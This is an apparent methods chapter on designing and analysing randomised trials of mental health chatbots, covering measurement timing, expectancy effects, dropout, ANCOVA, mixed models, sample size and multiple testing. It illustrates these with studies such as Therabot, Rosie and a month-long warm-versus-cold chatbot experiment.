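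Shi and colleagues used the same trial to study whom people would choose to discuss personal issues with. The share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among people assigned personal topics and from 24.9% to 34.4% among those free to choose their topics, but fell from 20.2% to 19.0% among those assigned impersonal topics. Because the topic conditions were assigned at random, this is better evidence than any of the findings about heavy use. But the personal and impersonal groups already differed by 11 points at the start. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap between groups of about 330, so the exclusions may have made the groups less alike.

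### Careless participants and AI respondents

Many of these experiments recruited through online panels such as Prolific, whose members answer surveys for small payments. Some members hardly read the instructions. In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, 31% of people couldn't correctly recall what the researchers had told them about the task. In the second, which repeated the label on every page and added a picture, 17% failed the check. Zhao lost 19% of participants to an attention check, while Shi and colleagues lost under 1%. The failure rate evidently depends heavily on how hard the question is.

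Careless answers usually hide effects. If a fifth of participants in each group answer at random, a true difference of 0.6 points shrinks to about 0.48. Removing these participants makes sense, but researchers should check for them before assigning people to groups. Festor and colleagues checked at the end, and were left with 268 people in the AI-label group, 218 in the human-label group and 155 in the group without a label. If the groups began at equal size, half of the last group was lost, and the remaining participants may no longer have been comparable across groups.

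AI-written answers are a more serious threat because they look like the answers of attentive participants. In a 2025 study by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, about a third of Prolific participants admitted using a language model to help with open-ended questions. The same year, Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. It could also infer a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it. In a chatbot trial, such a respondent would chat and report feeling better. If people's mood rises by an average of 0.6 points, but a tenth of the participants are programs reporting a rise of 3, the measured average rise is 0.84.

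Current models are more capable than those of 2025, so passing an attention check or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out) is now poor evidence that a respondent is human. Blocking paste and recording keystrokes can catch a person who copies an answer from ChatGPT, but a program can type one letter at a time, with mistakes. Recruiting through a university or clinic that already knows the participants, or holding a short video call with each one, protects better. Both make studies smaller and more expensive, and a call may discourage people who want to stay anonymous.

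### Remedies and their limits

The simplest precaution against unequal expectations is to ask participants how much improvement they expect, from 0 to 10, after they learn their group but before their first session. The six-question Credibility/Expectancy Questionnaire measures expectations more thoroughly. If the chatbot group averages 7 and the booklet group 4, expectation could explain part of any difference in outcome. Adjusting for these answers statistically won't fully solve the problem, because people who expect more improvement may also differ in other ways, and asking the question may raise their hopes.

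It is better to make the comparison as credible as the chatbot from the start. A team can show descriptions of both to a few dozen people who aren't in the trial and rewrite them until readers expect about the same benefit from each. This works for the first session, but by the second week people judge by experience, and a dull booklet will lose credibility however well the team introduced it.

When both groups get a chatbot, researchers can hide from participants which one is new, as in the blinded Woebot trial. They should ask participants early on to guess which version they have. Later guesses are hard to interpret, because people who feel better may conclude they have the better version. Even with blinding, researchers would need a third group to measure how much of the improvement in both groups is a placebo response.

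Neutral wording reduces the pressure to report success. "How do you feel right now?" is better than "How much better do you feel?", and the instructions can say that bad experiences are as useful to the team as good ones. But anyone who rates their mood before and after talking to a mental health chatbot can still guess the aim. In 2018, Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth proposed a way to measure how much such guesses matter. Researchers tell a random half of an extra sample that they expect high ratings and the other half that they expect low ones. If average mood differs by only 0.1 points between the halves, the wish to please is unlikely to explain a rise of 0.6 points.

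Questionnaires should be on a separate page that doesn't look like the chatbot, with a note that neither the chatbot nor its makers will have access to individual answers. The note must be true, so an independent team may need to hold the data. This removes the awkwardness of criticising the chatbot directly to it, but participants who like the researchers may still want to please them with favourable answers.

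## When to measure, and for how long

Suppose a conversation at 6 p.m. raises a student's mood by 10 points out of 100, and the gain halves every hour. She is still 5 points above her usual mood at 7 p.m., but only about 1 point above at 9 p.m. Ratings just before and after the conversation show a 10-point gain, while a rating the next morning shows none. Averaged over her 16 waking hours, the gain is about 0.9 points, so a questionnaire about her past week will probably miss it even if she talks to the chatbot every day.

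A team therefore has to decide in advance how long an improvement must last to count as a success, and schedule its measurements accordingly.

### Five schedules

| When people answer | What it can detect | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after each session | Immediate change, and whether it shrinks from one session to the next | Whether the change outlasts the session | People can easily guess the aim |
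| Several times a day, by phone | How many hours a lift lasts | Gradual changes in symptoms | Interruptions and missed prompts |
| Weekly | When improvement starts, stops or reverses | Ups and downs within a day | Fatigue, and a weekly reminder to use the chatbot |
| At the start and end | Overall change | A benefit that came and went in between | Everything depends on one final answer |
| Months later | Whether a benefit lasts, or appears late | When it faded, if it did | Dropout and a long wait for results |

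Of these schedules, only phone prompts would reveal the three-hour fade in the example. But people tend to ignore their phones while driving, working or arguing, so the prompts they miss may fall at their worst moments. If chatbot users skip fewer prompts than the comparison group, the two groups' answers aren't comparable.

Later follow-ups are rarer because they take a long time and participants drop out. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a 12-week student trial that tested everyone again three months after treatment ended. If the waitlist group gets the chatbot before a later follow-up, the team can no longer compare treated and untreated participants, so it has to plan the follow-up before promising the waitlist group a start date.

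Most teams can combine schedules. A two-month trial might use a quick mood rating before and after each session, and a full symptom scale at the start, at the end and three months later.

### How questions change the answers

People report more distress the first time they answer a questionnaire, but answering repeatedly can also change their mood or how they respond. Someone who rates her mood every evening may notice that Sundays are bad and arrange to see a friend, or she may start to brood. She may remember giving a 5 last week and choose a 6 to show progress. By the tenth round, she may choose the middle of every scale just to finish.

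Asking every group the same questions on the same days removes most of the questions' own effect from the comparison. Suppose weekly questions by themselves lower depression scores by 0.5 points, and a chatbot lowers them by another 1.5. If both groups answer weekly, the difference is still 1.5. If only the chatbot group answers weekly, because the questions are built into the app, the difference is 2.0, which includes the effect of the questions.

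Survey questions can change how people use the chatbot, and giving every group the same schedule doesn't solve this. A survey every Sunday also reminds people to open the app, so the trial may find a benefit that ordinary users, who get no reminders, wouldn't get. To check, a team can randomly assign half of each group to answer only at the start and end. If the chatbot's advantage is much smaller in that half, the extra surveys contributed to the benefit.

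People's opinions of a chatbot can also change over repeated conversations. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. Some people's chatbots remembered earlier conversations or had a summary of their personal details, and the rest had neither. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on the number of days than on personalisation. If the study had tested only the personalised versions, these changes could easily have looked like effects of personalisation. But everyone also answered questions every day, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more conversations from that of more questions.

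### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

The most detailed evidence on timing comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The study enrolled 2,028 UK adults to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% were still taking part on the last day.

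The researchers studied what happens when a chatbot behaves like someone seeking a relationship. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B using a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations. Adding the vector made the model joke, express feelings and claim experiences of its own in a warm, personal manner, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. Written instructions could have produced similar personalities, but users can change those by asking for a different manner. When simulated users did this halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of warmth, and the steered model by less than 0.25.

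Kirk and colleagues assigned people to a version at random. They also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or UK politics, with a chatbot that either remembered earlier conversations or did not. The schedule had three layers:

- **Every session:** people rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was. Those discussing personal matters also marked their mood on an affect grid before and after the conversation.
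- **Every Friday:** people answered questions about attachment, such as how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over.
- **Before and after the month:** people completed scales of depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact. The researchers combined these into one score for emotional health and one for social health.

This design is expensive. The researchers paid £12 an hour, so if a session, including its questions, takes 15 minutes, 20 sessions each for 2,000 people would cost about £120,000, compared with £6,000 for one session each.

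After a conversation, people with the warmer versions rated their mood 2.53 points higher on a 100-point scale than people with the colder versions (95% interval 1.37 to 3.69), after adjustment for their mood beforehand. This is a difference between chatbots, so it doesn't show how much either kind improved mood compared with no conversation.

Over the month, mood after a conversation fell by 0.12 points per session with the warmer versions and by 0.04 with the colder ones. If both declines were linear, the warmer versions' advantage shrank from about 3.3 points in the first session to 1.8 in the last. Only the decline with the warmer versions was statistically significant, which doesn't establish that the two declines differed.

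Kirk and colleagues measured how the immediate lift changed from session to session. They didn't ask people how they felt a few hours later, so this fading is different from the fading in the opening example.

At the end of the month, emotional health was the same with the warm and cold versions (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05). Social health did not differ significantly either (0.04, interval −0.02 to 0.10). Both intervals rule out all but very small differences.

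This is unsurprising given the mood result. If the full 2.53-point advantage lasted two hours after each conversation, it would raise average mood over a 16-hour day by about 0.3 points.

People randomly assigned to discuss personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to discuss politics (−0.06, from −0.11 to −0.01). The first group also rated their own mood up to 40 times, while the second group rated their views on policy. Frequent attention to mood, rather than the topic itself, might explain part of the difference.

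In the first session, people rated the warmer versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones more. A single-session study would have overstated the lasting difference almost threefold.

### Saying goodbye

Participants sacrifice nothing when they give a rating, so Kirk and colleagues added a choice that involved giving up unpaid time. At the very end, they told people that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to their chatbot or finish immediately for the same pay. The 44% who said goodbye had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than those who left (65.6 against 35.9 out of 100), which suggests that the choice reflects attachment to some extent.

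Saying goodbye reflects other things as well. People said goodbye to the coldest version surprisingly often, some perhaps out of politeness or curiosity, so the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

To test whether a month of use made a difference, the researchers ran a separate study in which 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey five weeks later. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session (odds ratio 2.02). If 44% of the month-long group said goodbye, this implies that about 28% did so after one session. The rate was therefore closer to one and a half times as high after a month, although Kirk and colleagues describe the month-long group as twice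 as likely to say goodbye.

People were not randomly assigned to the two studies. Both samples came from the same recruitment pool, but someone who signs up for 20 sessions may be lonelier, keener on AI or more patient than someone who signs up for one. The month-long group also had daily contact with the researchers and answered far more questions. The same limits apply to the finding that a month of political conversations was associated with better emotional health than a single session (0.09 standard deviations), while a month of personal conversations was not (0.01). The published interval for the 0.09 figure is 0.08 to 0.25, which isn't centred on 0.09, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

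Comparisons within each study are safer. After a month, people who used warmer versions were 5.83 points out of 100 more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people who used colder ones. After a single session, the difference at follow-up was 1.29 points and not significant.

The weekly questions show how much the end of a study can affect its final measurement. Sadness about the week's conversations ending rose by an average of 1.92 points a week, but most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot altogether. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of people as showing signs of dependency because their sadness rose over the month while their liking for the chatbot fell. Each person gave only four weekly ratings, the last on the day they parted with the chatbot, so that share could be considerably lower among people who expect to keep theirs.

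### Advice that people followed

One conversation can influence what people do for weeks without making them feel better. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not*, had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine randomly assigned groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth talked about a hobby or interest. Everyone answered questions about mood, symptoms and well-being before the conversation, straight after it and two to three weeks later, when about 95% returned.

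By then, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot also made suggestions. Some may have said so because they wanted to seem cooperative.

Straight after the conversation, well-being was about 0.09 standard deviations lower in the advice groups than in the hobby group (interval 0.03 to 0.15). At follow-up it was 0.02 lower (interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher), so the advice had no detectable benefit over the hobby conversations.

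Accounts of the immediate effect disagree, even within the paper. Its abstract says that personal advice temporarily reduced well-being, while its discussion describes a temporary boost from talking to the chatbot, particularly about hobbies. The difference of 0.09 fits both descriptions. Well-being might have risen by 0.10 after talk about hobbies and by 0.01 after advice, or it might have risen by 0.04 after talk about hobbies and fallen by 0.05 after advice. The comparison shows only that people felt a little worse after discussing a problem than after discussing a hobby.

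The immediate effect on mood may have been larger than 0.09. The well-being score combined 90 questions, many of which normally cover the past week or longer, and this dilutes any change in mood.

The follow-up suits these questions much better, but the trial took no measurements in between, so it can't show whether the difference vanished within an hour or after ten days. Without a group that had no conversation, it also can't show whether either kind of chat was better than none.

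People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true of suggestions about their hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues point out that motivated people may be more likely both to act on advice and to feel better. They also looked for harm that averages could hide. By the follow-up, roughly 6% to 8% of people had moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety, or had clearly got worse, and the rates were similar in every group.

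### A year with Rosie

The longest of these trials tested Rosie, a chatbot that answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers. Gallagher (2026) reports in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* that researchers randomly assigned 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups in the United States to Rosie or to a book club that sent them a children's book every month. After 12 months, the differences in anxiety and depression between the groups were close to zero.

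| Scale | Rosie minus book club | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GAD-7 (anxiety) | 0.10 | −0.77 to 0.96 |
| PHQ-9 (depression) | −0.23 | −1.05 to 0.59 |

The trial is good evidence that Rosie did not reduce average symptoms by much more than a point, but we can learn little from it about therapy chatbots, because Rosie isn't one. The University of Maryland's *Pocket-Sized Support for New Parents* lists medication doses, breastfeeding and sleep among its topics. The developers hoped that reliable information would ease worry, but Norell, Marin Gutierrez and colleagues (2026) state in *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* that they did not design it to provide psychotherapy.

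Participants also had few symptoms to relieve. The median starting score was 3 on the PHQ-9 and 2 on the GAD-7, so at least half could not have improved by the 3.3 points that depressed patients tend to notice. In this group, a chatbot could mainly help by preventing new cases, and a year is a sensible period for detecting that. But the estimate is very imprecise. Moderate to severe depression was 1.28 times as common among Rosie users as in the book club group (interval 0.70 to 2.36). If 10% of the book club group had depression that severe, between 7% and 24% of Rosie users could have it.

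The Therabot trial had a different population and a shorter schedule. Gallagher reports that depression scores in people with clinically significant symptoms fell by 6.13 points after four weeks with Therabot and by 2.63 points on the waitlist. At eight weeks, four weeks after the planned treatment ended, scores had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22 points. The advantage therefore lasted at least a month, but we can't tell from these figures whether it would last a year.

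A long gap between measurements also makes people rely on memory. Among those who were pregnant when they joined, Rosie users reported 1.40 times as many pregnancy complications at 12 months (1.02 to 1.92), but analyses of all the surveys did not confirm this. The researchers suggest that Rosie may have made users more aware of symptoms, or that the result is due to chance. Medical records, or questions soon after the birth, would help settle this.

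### When the software changes during the trial

A chatbot may well change during a year-long study. The Rosie trial enrolled people from October 2023 to December 2024, and the last finished in December 2025. The Spanish version that Norell and colleagues describe runs on Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in July 2024. If the English version ever used that model, the first participants must have started on something else.

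A randomised comparison is still fair if the chatbot is updated in the middle of the trial, but the result is an average over two versions. Suppose a chatbot beats a booklet by 2 points before an update and by 0.5 points after it. If half of the participants used each version, the average advantage will be 1.25 points, which is true of neither version. Updates can also be mistaken for psychological change. If a provider makes its model blander in week three, people's enthusiasm will seem to fade. Kirk and colleagues used the same steered model throughout, so an update can't explain the fading they found. Staggered start dates make an update easier to detect, as they do with exams and other outside events.

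The simplest protection is to freeze the system before the first participant starts. Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 people, found that the model sometimes made conversations more emotional, and changed its instructions in every condition before the main study. Freezing is easiest with an open-weight model, which a team can download and run on its own computers, as Rosie's developers did for the Spanish version. With a commercial model, the team depends on the provider to keep the chosen version available.

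"ChatGPT" or "GPT-4o" is too vague a description of what participants used. Luettgau and colleagues give the exact version of GPT-4o, dated 13 May 2024. They also used a second model to check every reply and replace any that looked harmful, so their results apply to GPT-4o with that filter. For every conversation, a team should store:

- the date and the model's full version name
- the hidden instructions and settings, including how much randomness the replies contain
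- the version of any safety filter or document library
- whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations, and what it had stored

Providers can alter a service without changing the model's name. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. The update was live for only a few days, but that was long enough to affect some sessions in a study with daily sessions. To catch such changes, a team can send the chatbot the same 50 test messages every week and compare the replies. Replies vary even when the service hasn't changed, so the team should send each message several times before the trial to learn how much variation is normal.

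Sometimes a team has to change a frozen system, for example because it responds badly to a suicidal user. The team should make the fix at once for all users, record the time, and report the results before and after the change as well as the overall result. If the change comes halfway through, the before and after estimates will each have a margin of error about 1.4 times that of the overall estimate.

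## Analysing the change

By the end of a trial, researchers have two or more scores from most participants and must work out from them what effect the chatbot had. The Therabot trial is a useful example because its most widely quoted figure is about twice as large as the benefit it found.

Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published the trial in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They randomly assigned 106 adults to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. All 210 had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and some had more than one of these. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) explains that the team trained Therabot on simulated therapy dialogues written by experts. The app prompted people to use it every day for four weeks, and they could then use it as they liked for another four.

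The trial tested Therabot under human supervision. According to *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, a summary from the Dartmouth research centre C4TBH, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. The results may not apply to Therabot without that supervision.

### Where the 51% comes from

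Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a 51% average reduction in symptoms among people with depression. This figure covers only the people who got Therabot, and the waitlist group improved too. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* gives the average changes in PHQ-9 scores for the 142 people with depression, with standard deviations in brackets.

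| Change since the start | Therabot | Waitlist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 4 | −6.13 (6.12) | −2.63 (6.03) | −3.50 |
| Week 8 | −7.93 (5.97) | −4.22 (5.94) | −3.71 |

If a fall of 7.93 points is a 51% reduction, people started at about 15.5. A waitlist group that started at the same level would have improved by 27%. The estimated benefit of getting Therabot instead of waiting is therefore 24 percentage points, or 3.71 points on the scale. The rest of the improvement, about half, also occurred on the waitlist, probably through regression to the mean and natural recovery.

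The effect size also depends on whether the researcher uses the change within one group or the difference in change between groups. At week 8, the Therabot group's change divided by its standard deviation is 7.93 / 5.97 = 1.33. The difference between the two groups' changes divided by the pooled standard deviation of the changes is 3.71 / 5.96 = 0.62.

Published effect sizes for this trial are larger than 0.62. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy* (Kabrel, 2025) cites about 0.8 for depression. Heinz and colleagues derived their effect sizes from odds ratios, using a model that treats scores as ordered categories, so they aren't directly comparable with a d calculated from means, such as the 0.33 in the Flourish trial.

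If the 142 people were split evenly between the two groups, the 95% confidence interval for the difference at week 4 is about 1.5 to 5.5 points. This is good evidence that Therabot was better than waiting, but the benefit could be modest or very large.

Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, told Dartmouth that the improvements were comparable to those reported for outpatient therapy. The trial had no therapy group, so this comparison relies on figures from other studies. Kabrel also points out that nobody in the trial was blinded, and that people may expect a lot from such a fluent chatbot. He suggests comparing it with a chatbot that converses without using therapeutic methods.

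### Significant in one group, but not in the other

Researchers sometimes mistakenly conclude that a chatbot was better because, when they tested each group's change separately, only the chatbot group improved significantly. Randomising the groups does not fix this mistake. Suppose eight people use a chatbot, eight read a leaflet, and everyone rates their mood from 0 to 10 before and after.

| Group | Each person's change | Mean | p-value for the change |
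|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.007 |
| Leaflet | 3, −1, 2, 0, 1, −1, 2, 0 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The chatbot group improved by an average of only 0.25 points more than the leaflet group, with a 95% interval from −1.0 to 1.5 (p = 0.68). The improvement is significant only in the chatbot group, but the leaflet readers' changes varied more, which made the test for their group less likely to reach significance.

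Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, simulated 10,000 trials of two equally effective treatments, with 30 people in each group. In 37% of the trials, one group improved significantly and the other did not. Comparing the groups directly gave a false positive in 4.6% of trials, close to the intended 5%.

If each of the two groups has a probability P of showing a significant improvement, the error rate is the probability that exactly one does so, which is 2P(1 − P). This reaches 50% when P is 0.5, which is common in small trials. With three equally effective treatments, the chance that some show a significant improvement and others do not can reach 75%.

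Separate tests can also miss a real difference. Bland and Altman describe a trial in which patients awaiting surgery received either simple or detailed information about it. Anxiety fell significantly only with the simple information. The researchers concluded that the groups differed, which happened to be right, but they needed a direct comparison to show it. Separate confidence intervals for each group have the same weakness.

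### Change scores and ANCOVA

The simplest valid comparison in a randomised trial uses only the follow-up scores, but it can mislead if one group happened to start higher, because it ignores baseline scores. Comparing changes overcorrects for this, because the group that started higher tends to regress further toward the mean, and this is counted as improvement.

Analysis of covariance, or ANCOVA, estimates from the data how much the first score should count:

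follow-up score = a + b × first score + c × group + error

Here "group" is 1 for the chatbot and 0 for the comparison. The number c is the estimated effect of the chatbot, the expected difference in follow-up scores between two people with the same first score but in different groups. The analysis would compare follow-up scores alone if b were 0 and changes if b were 1, but b usually lies in between.

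The Guangzhou trial shows how much this can matter. The student counsellors' clients started 1.20 points above the chatbot users on the GAD-7 and finished 0.44 points below them. The published averages don't give b, but 0.5 is a reasonable guess.

| Analysis | b | Counsellors' advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up scores alone | 0 | 0.44 |
| ANCOVA | 0.5 | 1.04 |
| Change scores | 1 | 1.64 |

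The estimate based on changes is almost four times the one based on follow-up scores. With 30 people per group, all three estimates are imprecise, but ANCOVA gives the fairest one.

According to *Does Exercise Improve Cognitive Performance*, methodologists agree that researchers should prefer ANCOVA to change scores in randomised trials. They don't agree on this for studies where people chose their own group, because groups that differ at the start for reasons other than chance may not regress towards the same average. Vickers and Altman, quoted in *Simulation-based power calculations for planning a two-stage individual participant data meta-analysis*, note that ANCOVA gains little precision over change scores when first and follow-up scores correlate above about 0.8.

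Some teams first test whether the groups differ significantly at the start and adjust only if they do. Bland and Altman call such tests meaningless in a randomised trial, since any difference must be due to chance. They recommend adjusting for the first score in every case because doing so makes the estimate more precise.

### Mixed models for repeated measurements

Basic ANCOVA uses one follow-up score per person and leaves out anyone who lacks it. If a team has measured people several times, it can use all their scores in a mixed model. One version is

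score of person i at week t = a + uᵢ + mₜ + cₜ × groupᵢ + error

The term uᵢ is how far that person's scores tend to lie above or below the average. The term mₜ is the average change in the comparison group by week t, and cₜ is the extra change in the chatbot group. Randomisation makes the groups alike on average at the start, so the researcher can set c₀ to zero. In the Therabot trial, c₄ would be about −3.5 and c₈ about −3.7.

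Including uᵢ matters because three scores from one person carry less information than scores from three people. If a researcher treated three scores from each of 142 people as 426 independent observations, the confidence interval for the average difference between the groups would be too narrow.

When there are only a few planned measurements, it is safer to estimate the difference between groups at each one separately, as the equation above does, than to fit a straight line to each group. From week 4 to week 8, depression scores fell by another 1.80 points with Therabot and by 1.59 on the waitlist, so nearly all of the difference arose in the first four weeks, when the app was sending daily prompts. A straight-line model would put the gap at week 4 at about 2.4 points instead of 3.5.

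### How much one person has to change

To judge whether one person's change is larger than measurement error, researchers often use the reliable change index, which Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax published in 1991:

index = change / [SD × √2 × √(1 − r)]

SD is the standard deviation of scores and r is the scale's reliability. SD × √(1 − r) is the typical error in one score, and the √2 accounts for error in both scores. If someone hasn't changed, the index falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time.

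With an SD of 5 and a reliability of 0.84, the denominator is 5 × 1.414 × 0.4 = 2.83. A change must therefore exceed 1.96 × 2.83, or about 5.5 points, which means at least 6 on a whole-number scale. With a reliability of 0.92, 4 points would be enough. Researchers sometimes use internal consistency for r, which is how well answers to the scale's questions agree at one sitting. It leaves out day-to-day fluctuation and can make the threshold too low.

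*Supported Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Programs for Depression, Anxiety, and Stress* shows that a group's average score can improve even when most of its members show no reliable change. Students' average PHQ-9 score fell from 9.5 to 6.5 over eight weeks, conventionally a medium effect. Of the 53 students with follow-up scores, 16 improved reliably, 36 showed no reliable change, and one got reliably worse.

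Reliable change doesn't show what caused the improvement. In *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Psychological Distress Associated With the COVID-19 Pandemic*, half of the treated group improved reliably on a depression scale, but so did about 30% of the control group. If individual changes followed a bell curve, the published Therabot figures imply that about 54% of people with Therabot and 32% on the waitlist improved by at least 6 points by week 4. Therabot would then have produced reliable improvement in about 22 more people per 100 than the waitlist.

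Some people start with scores too low to show reliable improvement. *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy Service* points out that someone who starts at 5 on the PHQ-9 can't improve by 6 points. In the Rosie trial, this applied to at least half of the participants. A team should report how many people started high enough to pass the threshold for reliable improvement.

A lower score may not mean that someone feels better. In *How much change is enough*, a study of depression in UK primary care, scores also fell among patients who said they felt the same. Patients with more severe symptoms needed a larger fall before they reported feeling better.

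### When people leave

*Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) pooled 41 randomised trials of mostly rule-based mental health chatbots. On average, about 22% of people assigned to a chatbot had dropped out by the end of the programme. Dropout was 18% in trials of up to eight weeks and 27% in longer ones, and ranged from 0% to 71% across individual trials.

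The odds of dropping out were 1.28 times as high with a chatbot as in the comparison groups (95% interval 1.10 to 1.48). The paper labels these figures log odds ratios but interprets them as ordinary odds ratios. In the shorter trials, the ratio was 1.52 against waitlists and 0.96 against active comparisons. People on a waitlist have to stay in the study to get the chatbot, which may explain the difference between the two ratios.

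Uneven dropout, as in the ChatMind trial of Kuta and colleagues, can create an apparent benefit where there is almost none. Suppose 100 people get a chatbot and 100 get a booklet. In the chatbot group, 70 finish, and their depression scores fall by 4 points on average. The other 30 find the chatbot useless and leave, and their scores fall by only 1 point. In the booklet group, 95 finish, and everyone, including the five who leave, improves by 3 points on average. Among those who finish, the chatbot group improves by 1 point more than the booklet group, but when everyone is counted, the difference is only 0.1 points.

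| Analysis | Chatbot | Booklet | Chatbot's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people who finished | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Everyone, if their scores were known | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Everyone, counting missing people as unchanged | 2.8 | 2.85 | −0.05 |

Analysing only the people who finished a study, often called completers, makes the chatbot look better than it is because it excludes dissatisfied users who dropped out. Shao and colleagues warn of this problem in the student trials they reviewed.

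An intention-to-treat analysis keeps everyone in their assigned group, whether or not they used the chatbot, so it estimates the effect of offering the chatbot. In the review of 41 trials, 71% reported an intention-to-treat analysis.

Readers can't tell from that label how the researchers dealt with missing scores. Counting missing people as unchanged hides the harm if a chatbot made them worse before they left, even though the method seems cautious. It can also bias the comparison against the group that lost more people.

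A mixed model uses whatever scores people gave before they left. It assumes that scores are missing at random, which *The acceptability, adherence, and preliminary effectiveness of a digital treatment for adolescents* explains as the assumption that variables already measured can account for who is missing. In *Effectiveness and Lessons Learned From an Occupational E-Mental Health Intervention*, people who dropped out had started with more depression, anxiety and stress. A model that includes these scores can allow for that. But if someone was doing well at week 4, got much worse in week 6 and left before being measured again, the decline is not recorded in the data.

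Researchers can't test this assumption directly, but they can find out how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion. They first estimate the missing scores from the observed ones, then make the estimates for the chatbot group worse, one point at a time. Suppose a chatbot has an advantage of 1.5 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 2.6, and a quarter of its users are missing. Each point added to the missing users' depression scores lowers the advantage by about 0.25 points. If the interval keeps its width, it will reach zero once those users are 1.6 points worse than estimated (0.4 / 0.25). They could easily be that much worse, so the result would be fragile. If they had to be 8 points worse, readers could be much more confident in the result.

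The Therabot result passes such a test easily, because only seven of the 210 participants left the study. If all seven had been among 71 depressed people in the Therabot group and had not improved at all, that group's average fall at week 4 would shrink from 6.13 to about 5.5 points, still 2.9 points more than the waitlist group's.

Preventing missing answers is better than estimating them. People who delete the app can still fill in the final questionnaire, so the team should ask them to and pay them the same for it as everyone else.

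### Enough people to find a small effect

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* pooled 14 randomised trials and found an average effect of 0.30 on symptoms. The effect in a new trial is likely to fall between −0.85 and 1.67 (the 95% prediction interval). Despite this wide range, 0.30 is a more realistic basis for planning than the large effects in some early trials.

A trial needs about 178 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 from follow-up scores alone. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019) gives formulas that multiply this number by 2 − 2r for change scores and by 1 − r² for ANCOVA, where r is the correlation between first and follow-up scores.

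| Correlation | Follow-up scores | Change scores | ANCOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 178 | 249 | 162 |
| 0.5 | 178 | 178 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 178 | 107 | 91 |

Change scores are less precise than follow-up scores when the correlation between first and follow-up scores is below 0.5, because subtracting a weakly related first score mostly adds noise. In 20 health trials, Walters and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.50, with half of the correlations between 0.41 and 0.60. Correlations tended to be lower when the measurements were further apart. A team that assumes a correlation of 0.7 when planning its study will have recruited too few people if the correlation turns out to be 0.5.

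Dropout raises the number again. If 22% of people leave, the team has to recruit about 171 per group (133 / 0.78) to end up with 133. For an effect of 0.2, it would need about 385 per group.

Small trials also exaggerate the effects they find. With 30 people per group and no adjustment for baseline scores, a difference has to reach about 0.52 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.2, every significant result in the chatbot's favour will be more than two and a half times the true size.

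### Many outcomes and a plan made in advance

The Therabot trial had three primary outcomes (depression, anxiety and weight concerns), measured at weeks 4 and 8, which makes six main tests. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest adjustment for multiple tests, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.0083. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives but misses fewer real effects. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/6, the second with 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is above its threshold.

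| Outcome | Week | p-value | Holm's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 8 | 0.0003 | 0.0083 |
| Depression | 4 | 0.0008 | 0.0100 |
| Anxiety | 4 | 0.001 | 0.0125 |
| Anxiety | 8 | 0.003 | 0.0167 |
| Weight concerns | 4 | 0.008 | 0.0250 |
| Weight concerns | 8 | 0.027 | 0.0500 |

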